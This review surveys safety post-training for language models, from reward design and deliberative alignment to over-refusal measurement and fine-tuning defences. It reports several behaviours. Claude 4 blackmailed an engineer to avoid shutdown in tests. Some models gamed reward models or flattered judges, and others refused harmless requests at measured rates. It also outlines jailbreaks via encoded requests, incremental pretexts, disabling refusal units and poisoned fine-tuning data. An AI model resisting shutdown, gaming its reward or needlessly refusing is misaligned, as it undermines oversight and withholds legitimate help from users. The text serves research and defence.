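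total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Suppose the reward model scores a preachy refusal at 1.2 and a plain one at 1.0. If criticising the user has a weight of −0.8 and the grader assigns a 90% probability that the preachy answer does so, that answer's total falls to 0.48 and the plain refusal scores higher. Mu and colleagues fitted the real weights on synthetic answers of known quality, which takes a few minutes on a laptop. They needed human labels for only 518 answers, which they used to tune the grader's instructions. The grader has to be a capable model, though. The largest one they tried judged 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 44%.

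They compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. Members of the team, who did not know which version had written which answer, judged the results:

| Training | Answers free of disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Only 70 requests in this test called for a refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations, an automatic grader found disallowed content in about 31% of answers from the helpfulness-only model, 4% from the model trained with rule-based rewards, and 0.2% from the model trained with human labels. Training with human labels therefore produced the safest model, but training with rule-based rewards led to far fewer needless refusals.

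### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has used versions of Constitutional AI since 2023. The earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, but the one published in January 2026 explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Claude uses the new constitution to write training documents, conversations and answers, and to rank possible answers for training later models.

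*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary chats with human feedback still made up most of the safety data for Claude 4, Anthropic's leading model family in 2025. The data included almost no tasks in which the model uses software tools. When tested on such tasks in fictional scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant behaves well only cut the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, brought it down to about 1%. Claude had drafted the answers in this set and then rewritten each one while referring to the relevant part of the constitution.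 Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%.

These tests measure how the model itself behaves, not whether it helps users do harm, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary misuse. The results do suggest that safety training on chats can leave gaps when developers give a model new kinds of work. Anthropic has since added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to its reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

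### Two teachers and one student

Reflection AI describes in unusual detail how it trained Beam, its open-weight model. The company made two copies of the same partly trained model. It trained one, the agentic teacher, on programming, mathematics and other tasks with checkable results, and the other, the alignment teacher, on safety, accuracy, instruction-following and helpful conversation.

Reflection AI began training its alignment teacher with supervised fine-tuning, using data in which 1.6% of the examples were about safety. A model that reasoned over the company's safety policy wrote the answers in those examples. In each round, the company trained a version of the teacher, searched for prompts that made it help with harm or refuse harmless requests, and added those prompts to the next round's data.

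In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. For safety tasks, a judge model passed responses that refused or redirected harmful requests and responses that complied with harmless ones. For jailbreaks, the judge also received the undisguised request. Safety tasks had a 5% weight in the training mixture, with five harmful requests for every harmless one.

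Supervised fine-tuning has to come before reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs. Reflection AI estimates that a behaviour's log-odds change at a rate proportional to g × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of answers that show it and g is how much better it scores than the alternatives. The log-odds of a refusal style found in half of all answers would therefore change about 25 times as fast as those of an equally rewarded style found in 1%. A related equation, fitted to a single run, predicted reward gains across 318 training runs fairly well (correlation 0.79).

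Reflection AI then merged the two teachers into one student, which first trained on example answers from both. Next, the student wrote its own answers, and one of the teachers computed its probability for every possible next token at each point. The loss is the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, which is zero when they are identical. If only two tokens were possible, and the student gave "Sure" 60% and "Sorry" 40% where the teacher gave them 10% and 90%, the loss would be 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75.

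The alignment teacher supervised the student on all safety prompts, and the agentic teacher supervised it on all programming tasks. Each instruction-following task had an equal chance of going to either teacher. The student roughly matched both teachers on most of the company's capability tests.

### Disagreement among the labellers

A reward model can only be as consistent as the people whose choices it learns from. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training data with 72% accuracy, and the choices of other contractors with 70% accuracy. Reflection AI had five people judge each pair of answers and averaged the judgments of the three who agreed most, which reduces noise but discards minority views.

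Even careful labellers pass on their assumptions to the model. When Mu and colleagues collected rankings of answers about self-harm, some annotators favoured answers with the number of an American suicide hotline, which would be useless to people elsewhere. The instructions labellers receive also affect what the model learns. Anthropic had earlier asked crowdworkers only which answer was more harmless. They rewarded stock phrases such as "I can't answer that", and the assistant learned to use them.

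Gaps in the labels can do more damage than disagreement between them. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety labels refused every harmless request in their test, and therefore had a perfect safety score. The data contained too few examples of needless refusals rated low, so the reward model did not learn to penalize them. Mu and colleagues had to fix the data before making the comparison above.

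### Answers that please the scorer

With enough training, a model learns to give answers that score well without being good. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it became overly harsh in response to harmful requests or attached reassurances to most of its replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

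Beam's training went wrong in a similar way. In an early version of the recipe, the alignment teacher's scores on a separate conversation test peaked and then collapsed because it had learned to exploit its reward model. The reward model also gave higher scores to longer answers, so Reflection AI subtracted a penalty for length. When the company rewarded the model for expressing the right degree of confidence in its facts, the model adjusted its wording to suit the judge. The company then switched to a simpler scheme, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer.

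The penalty for drift slows this process but doesn't prevent it. Reflection AI mainly protected against it by collecting new human ratings every two weeks, on answers from the latest version of the model, and readjusting its automatic judges to match. Before release, the judges predicted that people would prefer Beam's answers to a rival model's 56.5% of the time, and the actual figure was 56.3%. People can also reward the wrong things, including flattery, and OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update of GPT-4o in April 2025.

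Reward models are also unreliable in situations unlike their training data. Kutasov and colleagues used scores from Anthropic's reward model to select examples of good conduct. This worked even less well than using a language model as the judge, which had produced only a small improvement. They think the reward model was poor at identifying good conduct in those scenarios.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

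Helpfulness and safety conflict because a model trained to satisfy requests will satisfy harmful ones too. Bai and colleagues found that their helpfulness-only assistant became more harmful during training, probably because it grew more willing to answer questions such as how to make anthrax. But Mu and colleagues' helpfulness-only model became somewhat safer during reinforcement learning, perhaps because the training data rewarded politeness.

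After supervised fine-tuning, two further steps made Beam about 3.5% better at turning down harmful requests and about 1.6% worse at answering harmless ones. The first step, reinforcement learning for the alignment teacher, raised the rate of turning down harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the fine-tuned version and lowered the rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging the teachers then lowered the first rate by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. On Reflection AI's own conversation test, the released model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

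A larger model can ease the conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. When Reflection AI increased an early version of the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and training recipe, over-refusals fell by almost half. But the larger model was also about 3% less successful at refusing harmful requests.

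## Written rules, safe partial answers and needless refusals

Most of the training described so far teaches a model either to answer a request or to refuse it. To choose, the model has to guess why the user wants the information.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how easily a model can misjudge a user's intent. They gave o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, two versions of a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered in full, with calculations and a list of parts. The second asked for the same information more bluntly, and o3 refused in one sentence. A model that responds this way could refuse a fireworks technician who asks bluntly and fully answer a bomb-maker who writes like an engineer. Making the model stricter or more lenient would reduce one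 of these errors but increase the other.

### Training on the text of the rules

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes training a model to use those steps to recall the company's written safety policy and reason about it. OpenAI had already used this method on o1, its first reasoning model.

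Earlier methods used written rules only to produce training data. In Constitutional AI, for example, the assistant has to infer the principles from the answers it is trained on. Deliberative alignment puts the rules into the training text, in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It adds the relevant part of the policy to the system prompt for each safety-related request. The model then writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples.
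3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, chains of thought and answers. The reasoning still cites rules that no longer appear in the prompt, so the model has to learn the rules to reproduce it.
4. In reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policy scores the new answers.

People don't have to write any of the example answers. In one demonstration, a user asked how a porn site could take payments that the police couldn't trace. The user wrote the request in a simple letter-substitution code and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, went through the policy on helping people break the law and identified the code as a trick. It then refused.

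The main evidence for the method was OpenAI's report that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while also refusing fewer harmless requests.

Smaller models may not benefit as much from copying this reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, fine-tuned six small models on safety reasoning written by seven other models. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers, which resembled those they would have given before the training. Many of the models that had given a harmful answer on a single try gave mostly safe ones when the researchers drew eight answers to the same prompt.

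Pathmanathan and Huang used this to pick, from the eight answers, the one whose internal signals differed most from the original model's. Attack success rates fell by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests. Scores also fell by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test.

OpenAI had also trained o3 with deliberative alignment, but o3 still treated the two pyrotechnics questions differently. Better reasoning could not fix this, because the policy required the model to judge the request.

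### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI changed both the policy and the reward for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Under the old policy on wrongdoing, models had to refuse any request that looked too much like one for advice on committing a crime. The new policy prohibits answers that would make a harmful act materially easier, which generally includes step-by-step procedures and help with troubleshooting but not broad overviews. A model may therefore describe commonly known methods of car theft but not teach someone to use them.

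Intent still matters when the user states it. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should politely refuse to give them even general information it would give to others.

Safe-completion training begins with supervised fine-tuning, much as in deliberative alignment. The difference is that the example answers now come in three kinds:

- a full answer, when the request is harmless;
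- a safe completion, when the subject is restricted but not forbidden outright;
- a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives, when no part of the request is safe to fulfil.

The larger change is in reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues define the reward for answer *i* as

rᵢ = hᵢ × sᵢ

where hᵢ is helpfulness and sᵢ is safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy has a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation has 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. This is how severity enters the reward. Helpfulness can be direct, when the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, when it explains a refusal well and offers something useful instead. A high score on either kind is enough for a high hᵢ.

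Mu and colleagues added the scores in their work on rule-based rewards, so a very helpful answer can make up for a safety penalty. Multiplying the scores instead gives any answer with a safety score of 0 a total of 0, however helpful it is.

### One request under both schemes

Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars that have keyless entry. The user may own such a car, write crime novels or steal cars. The table shows how the two schemes might reward five answers. The scores are invented, and the refusal-training columns are simplified to 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one.

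| Answer | Refusal training, request labelled harmless | Refusal training, request labelled harmful | h | s | Safe-completion reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions with equipment | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with one detail too many | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Overview and how to prevent theft | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
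| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Under refusal training, the reward depends on whether the request is labelled harmless or harmful. If it is labelled harmless, full instructions get the same reward as a careful overview. If it is labelled harmful, the overview gets no reward, and a bare refusal gets as much as one with useful advice. Safe-completion training rewards the careful overview most, without anyone having to determine who the user is. If the user had announced a plan to steal a neighbour's car, the policy would forbid even the overview. Its safety score would drop to 0, and the refusal with advice would get the highest reward.

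The example also shows a weakness in the formula. The overview with one detail too many scores 0.48 overall, more than the perfectly safe refusal with advice. If the grader had given the overview a safety score of 0.4 instead of 0.6, its total would have been 0.32, less than the refusal's. The method therefore relies heavily on the grader penalizing small violations enough.

### GPT-5 against o3

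Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The versions differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, which is a more realistic test but less conclusive, because those two models differ in many other respects.

The models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, four times each. A reasoning model classified each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests. Safety stayed about the same elsewhere, except for a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

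Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point in the controlled pair. Part of that rise comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and safety advice scores 2, so a model could gain a point just by explaining its refusals.

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. In a test using 620 prompts related to biological weapons, another grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

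To check the automatic graders, the researchers had people judge answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
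| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The human judgments are better evidence because they don't depend on OpenAI's definition of safety. They suggest the training itself makes answers much more helpful without making them less safe. The safety gain in the controlled comparison is only three points, so some of GPT-5's advantage over o3 probably has other causes.

People who run an open-weight model may want a similar effect without retraining it. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's internal signals while it writes. The method intervenes only when those signals already point towards a refusal. It first pushes the model towards refusing, then gradually towards explaining the refusal and suggesting an alternative. On two small models, it produced more constructive answers to harmful requests, whereas earlier steering methods often produced stock phrases.

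### Whether partial answers add up

Safe-completion training scores one answer at a time, but a person planning harm could combine several. They could ask for an overview of the methods, then for the usual reasons those methods fail, then for how investigators detect them. Yuan and colleagues describe similar jailbreaks, in which the user starts with a respectable pretext, such as coursework, and nudges the model from general discussion towards materials and quantities. A flat refusal at the start would at least have given the user nothing to build on.

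A simple count of refusals also misses partial help, because it treats such an answer the same as full compliance. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models with requests for help with protein design. For the proteins with the highest biological risk, nine of 18 leading models tended to hedge and then help with part of the task.

Kwon and colleagues propose one remedy, the leakage rate, which is the percentage of answers offering an alternative that are themselves unsafe. In an invented example, if 80% of all answers offered an alternative and 5% of those were unsafe, 76% of all answers would contain a safe alternative (0.80 × 0.95). The measure counts harmful content within a single answer, but not a harmful plan assembled from several answers that are each safe.

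The objection applies even more strongly to refusal training. o3 gave a complete answer to the engineer's version of the pyrotechnics question, so the user didn't need to combine partial answers. A safe completion withholds the quantities, settings and troubleshooting, and even ten general overviews may not supply them. The milder failures on biology support the same conclusion. A model should still refuse someone who reveals a harmful purpose.

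This is a good argument for preferring safe completions to refusal training. But Yuan and colleagues graded each answer separately, so their results don't show whether a patient user could combine partial answers from many conversations into something harmful. Finding such a user requires monitoring the account as well as training the model.

### Counting needless refusals

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving models harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. According to Weidener and colleagues, XSTest, which has 250 handwritten prompts, was the first test built for this purpose. OR-Bench, a later test, has 80,000 prompts. It tested 32 models and found that those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests.

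Recent models have nearly solved XSTest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models on eight sets of harmless prompts in August 2026. The results varied widely between an old set and two harder ones:

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
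| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |

These figures include only refusals that the model wrote itself. A separate filter stopped another 13.0% of the FalseReject prompts sent to Opus 5, so 28.7% of them would have gone unanswered in total. On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter accounted for almost three quarters of Opus 5's needless refusals, and retraining the model would not prevent those.

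Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. A common shortcut is to search answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Across all the prompts in Jordan's collection, including harmful ones, this method put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%. Two judge models that read the answers both classified the same 20.9% as refusals. The phrase search gave a higher figure because GPT-5 mini often opens with an apology and then answers anyway. For Opus 5, the search undercounted refusals, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

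Some researchers grade refusals instead of just counting them. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale: a direct answer, partial help, a plain refusal, a refusal that dwells on policy, and a refusal that scolds the user or rejects even safe related requests.

Specialists can have harmless requests refused much more often than these general tests suggest. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set repeated the same task with different proteins, ranging from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous pathogen. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless requests and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 3.8%.

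A low refusal rate on harmless requests is good only if the model still refuses harmful ones. The researchers therefore added 15 requests with an explicit harmful aim. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused these 96% of the time, but Mistral Large 3, which had refused almost none of the harmless requests, refused them only 1.3% of the time.

Weidener and colleagues measured how well a model separates levels of risk by subtracting its refusal rate for harmless proteins from its rate for the most dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 had the best result, 78.7 points, because it refused 81.7% of the most dangerous requests and only 3.0% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 refused all of the most dangerous requests but also 33.3% of the harmless ones, a difference of 66.7 points. Its successor, Opus 4.7, also refused all of the most dangerous requests, but it refused so many more harmless ones that the difference fell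 to 23.4 points.

This measure counts every refusal in the most dangerous group as correct, although those requests also had a legitimate research purpose. It is therefore a better measure of whether a model distinguishes between proteins than of whether its refusals are justified. The rise in refusals between the two Claude versions occurred mainly on harmless human proteins, so it doesn't depend on that assumption. Almost all refusals from Anthropic's models gave the same reason, so a filter around the model may be responsible for many of them.

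Refusal rates can be much lower in medicine. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall but 2% in Zulu, so an average can hide a problem that affects one group of users.

Developers can reduce needless refusals without making a model less capable. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied what the refusals in the training data contained, in some cases keeping only the reasons for refusing. This barely changed scores on six tests of general ability.

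Even when refusal rates fall, users may not be getting what they asked for. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly gave answers that seemed to comply but didn't do the task. For example, when the source text contained derogatory stereotypes, GPT-5 declined to repeat it word for word and offered a cleaned-up paraphrase, though a historian who needs the exact wording might prefer an honest refusal.

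### Gemini's pictures of people

Image generators can overcorrect too. In early February 2024, Google added pictures of people to its Gemini chatbot. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon got images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the tool apparently refused to draw white people. In *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, Morris (2024) reported on 22 February that Google had paused the feature. Critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke".

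Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the failure a day later in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the tool to avoid known faults of image generators, such as creating violent or sexual pictures or pictures of real people. Google also wanted requests for football players to show people of various ethnicities, but the tuning added variety even where it was plainly wrong, such as in pictures of a particular historical setting. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

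Only the second fault was over-refusal. In the first, the tool complied but applied a reasonable general rule where it didn't belong, so a test that counts refusals would have missed it. Google responded with a hot fix, a quick change that needs no retraining. Google switched off all pictures of people, including the many that had caused no trouble, and promised extensive testing before switching them back on. Raghavan denied that Google had meant to exclude any group, but did not explain how the tuning worked or why the model had become more cautious.

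### What users run into

Tests with prepared prompts show little about how people experience a refusal. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied that experience at the University of Chicago. They first read the late-2024 policies of 14 text and image tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney.

The policies covered forbidden content thoroughly, but the rules were spread across terms of service, help pages and other documents. Twelve of the 14 companies held users ultimately responsible for what they entered and generated. Only five clearly explained how users could appeal outside a legal dispute, and most of those processes covered restricted accounts, not blocked requests.

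The researchers then collected 1,123 Reddit posts about creative work with six of the tools and analysed a random sample of 130, along with 3,839 comments. They found examples of all six tools' safeguards stopping plainly malicious requests, which some users welcomed. Users also complained that the tools ignored context, for example when fantasy writers could not include a battle. For five of the six tools, users reported false alarms, inconsistent decisions and poor explanations.

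One user could not ask DALL-E for a "headshot", presumably because the word also refers to a shooting. Another was refused a picture of Batman marrying Catwoman but got a wedding picture of two other comic-book heroes. Asking the chatbot for a reason often made things worse. A separate filter had blocked the request, and the model had no record of why, so it invented an explanation. One user waited five months to get a banned account back. Another gave up on the tool after too many warnings for harmless prompts.

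People often post on Reddit because something has annoyed them, so the study shows what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are. The posts also end in October 2024, before GPT-5 was released. Safe completions may have made bare refusals from chatbots rarer since then, but they don't help with an image tool that blocks particular words.

The University of Chicago's summary of the study recommends using warnings instead of outright blocks where possible, and being more open about the rules, including publishing lists of banned words. Such lists would save honest users some guessing, but they would also show people trying to get around the rules which words to avoid. A working appeals process carries less of that risk and would help developers find the harmless requests their safeguards block.

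## Why trained refusals fail

A model trained to refuse a request can usually still fulfil it. Its knowledge of chemistry or fraud comes from pretraining, and post-training mainly changes which answers it is likely to give.

The exact solution behind direct preference optimisation multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. This factor can be tiny but never zero. With β at 0.1, an answer whose reward is one point lower than the alternatives becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to them. If the starting model gave a harmful answer 1% of the time, the trained model would give it about once in 2.2 million attempts. Real training only approximates this solution, but it also leaves the model able to produce the harmful answer, and anything that shifts the probabilities back can make that answer more likely again.

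The shift back can take very little training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Six training steps raised the share of test requests that got harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The test had 330 requests in 11 categories of harm, covering far more than 100 examples could teach, so most of the information in the harmful answers must already have been in the model.

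### The first few words

Qi and colleagues traced this weakness to safety training mainly changing the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. They took a set of harmful answers and compared the probabilities that a safety-trained model and its base model gave to each token. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that.

The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such an opening prevents most harmful answers even in a model without safety training. When researchers made base models begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma. Base models have learned from ordinary text that such an apology leads to a refusal, so safety training can succeed by changing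 little more than the opening.

The further an answer had gone without a refusal, the more likely the trained models were to continue it harmfully. The rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to more than 50%.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start with half a bomb recipe and then refuse to finish it. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that training could penalize.

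Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. When a model learns to imitate a refusal, the correction at each token is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 2%, but gives a later word 95% because the words before it make it likely. The corrections are then proportional to 0.98 and 0.05, so the first word's correction is about 20 times as large.

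Their proof assumes that the base model becomes almost certain of each later word. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probabilities rose after the first few words, but the researchers treat values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At 0.5, their bound on the size of the correction is too loose to rule anything out. The measurements therefore support the general explanation better than they support the theorem.

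### Carrying safety further into the answer

Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. This often made models more resistant to common jailbreaks. But in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, called deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient.

Later training methods have more effect on the later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages and measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer becomes. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average log-probability fell by 3.3 with ordinary safety training and by 9.0 with staged training. In natural logarithms, that means a typical token in this range became about 27 times less likely with ordinary training and about 8,100 times less likely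 with staged training.

A model may also detect harm late in an answer without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into a partly written answer, then measures the model's internal signals at that point. A simple linear test on those signals could separate harmful answers from harmless ones. The signals were much weaker at the words of the answer itself.

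*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned. It proposes having the model assess the request and commit to a decision before it starts the reply. Training then affects the whole assessment, most strongly near the decision, instead of having its effect concentrated in the first words of a refusal.

### Spreading refusals through the model

Refusals also depend mainly on a few thousand internal units, which anyone with the weights can disable with little effect on the model's other abilities. In November 2026, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tried to fix this weakness by training a model to refuse without those units.

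The researchers first identify the units that matter most for safety. They then fine-tune the model on preferred and rejected answers while switching those units off, a few at a time, starting with the most important. By the end, the model has to rely on other parts of the network to refuse. They then switch the original units back on, so the model has both the old and the new basis for refusing.

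The table shows results for four small models. The first two columns give the average harmfulness of answers, from 0 to 1, after an attack that disables safety units. The next two give the average success rate across ten kinds of jailbreak that need no access to the weights.

| Model | Units disabled: before | After | Jailbreaks: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 41.6% | 13.2% |
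| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 48.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 53.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 68.8% | 27.2% |

Fine-tuning improved resistance to jailbreaks even though the training data contained none. Switching off the right units also mattered, since Gemma's harmfulness score fell only to 0.52 when the researchers gave it the same fine-tuning with every unit left on. When the attack could disable up to three times as many units, Gemma's score rose slightly, from 0.23 to 0.27, but Llama-3-8B's more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.25.

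Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2% to 4% for Gemma and stayed level or fell for the other models. An earlier defence, Deep Refusal, made Llama-3-8B refuse 48% of the same prompts. However, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used 150 of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest for training and tested on the remaining 100, so the test prompts were very similar to the training prompts. They also did not test harmful fine-tuning, although anyone who can disable units in a downloaded model can also fine-tune it.

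### Harmful fine-tuning

Companies fine-tune models for ordinary tasks, such as summarising customer calls. If the training data includes some harmful examples, the model can stop refusing harmful requests while still summarising calls well. The company may not notice, because it is probably checking the summaries.

Shallow alignment helps explain why fine-tuning undoes safety training so quickly. A safety-trained model gives the opening of a harmful answer a very low probability, so when it is fine-tuned on such answers, its error and the resulting correction are largest there. In the experiment with 100 harmful examples, Qi and colleagues found that the model's predictions changed far more for the first few tokens, where safety training had acted most, than for later ones.

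Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that common, benign datasets had this effect, though less than harmful ones did. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the examples responsible. They ranked a standard set of instructions and answers by whether each produced internal signals closer to those of harmful answers or refusals.

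Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 randomly chosen examples from this set raised the attack success rate on one test from 3.5% to 18.5%. The rate was 39% with the 1,000 examples ranked most damaging and zero with the 1,000 ranked least damaging. The damaging examples tended to be long, point-by-point answers. Li and colleagues suggest that these work against the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests briefly. A customer's legitimate dataset could easily contain thousands of such answers.

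### Screening the customer's data

A provider that runs the fine-tuning on its own servers can first remove examples that would weaken the model's safety. Li and colleagues removed the 2,000 worst-ranked examples from sets of 10,000 about programming, medicine and mathematics. After training on programming, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate was 10.25%, compared with 14.5% when they removed examples at random, but the ranking made no difference after training on mathematics. They conclude that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

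*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains, mostly against deliberately contaminated data. The method first fine-tunes the model on all the customer's data and tests the result. If the model fails, the method calculates how each example would push the model's weights and compares this with the direction that would make the model safer. It removes the examples that push hardest in the opposite direction, fine-tunes the original model again on the rest, and repeats the test.

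The method finds the safer direction by comparing how likely the model is to begin its answer to a harmful request with "I" rather than "Sure". The defence therefore uses the same concentration on opening words that makes refusals fragile.

To test a defence called GradShield, researchers mixed 100 harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on them. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 96% to 99% of the time. With GradShield, they succeeded 0% or 1% of the time, and the models did about as well at their intended task. Llama Guard, a classifier that looks for openly harmful text, did nearly as well on Llama-3.1-8B, with a success rate of 7%. It did much worse on a different set of examples that looked harmless but weakened refusals. With those, attacks succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 53% with Llama Guard and 1% with GradShield.

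GradShield is less effective when most of the data is harmful. With 90% harmful examples, one round of filtering lowered the attack success rate only from 97% to 95%, and a second round brought it to 25%. The method also depends on the provider having a reliable safety test. The researchers do not cover harmful behaviour that such a test would miss, such as behaviour that appears only in response to a hidden trigger.

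### Hardening the model beforehand

A provider can also try to make a model resistant before any customer fine-tunes it. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined two existing methods. The first, Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal signals during safety training, in the direction that does most harm to its safe answers, and trains it to answer safely anyway. The second, Booster, simulates a small step of harmful fine-tuning and steers the model towards weights from which such a step achieves little. The combined update is

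g = g_safe + λ(g_harm − g′_harm)

Here g_safe is the gradient (the direction and size of the correction) from safety training with disturbed signals. The other two terms are the gradients from harmful data before and after the simulated step, and λ sets the weight of the defence against harmful updates. Each training step takes about four times as much computation as in ordinary safety training, but the provider does this training only once.

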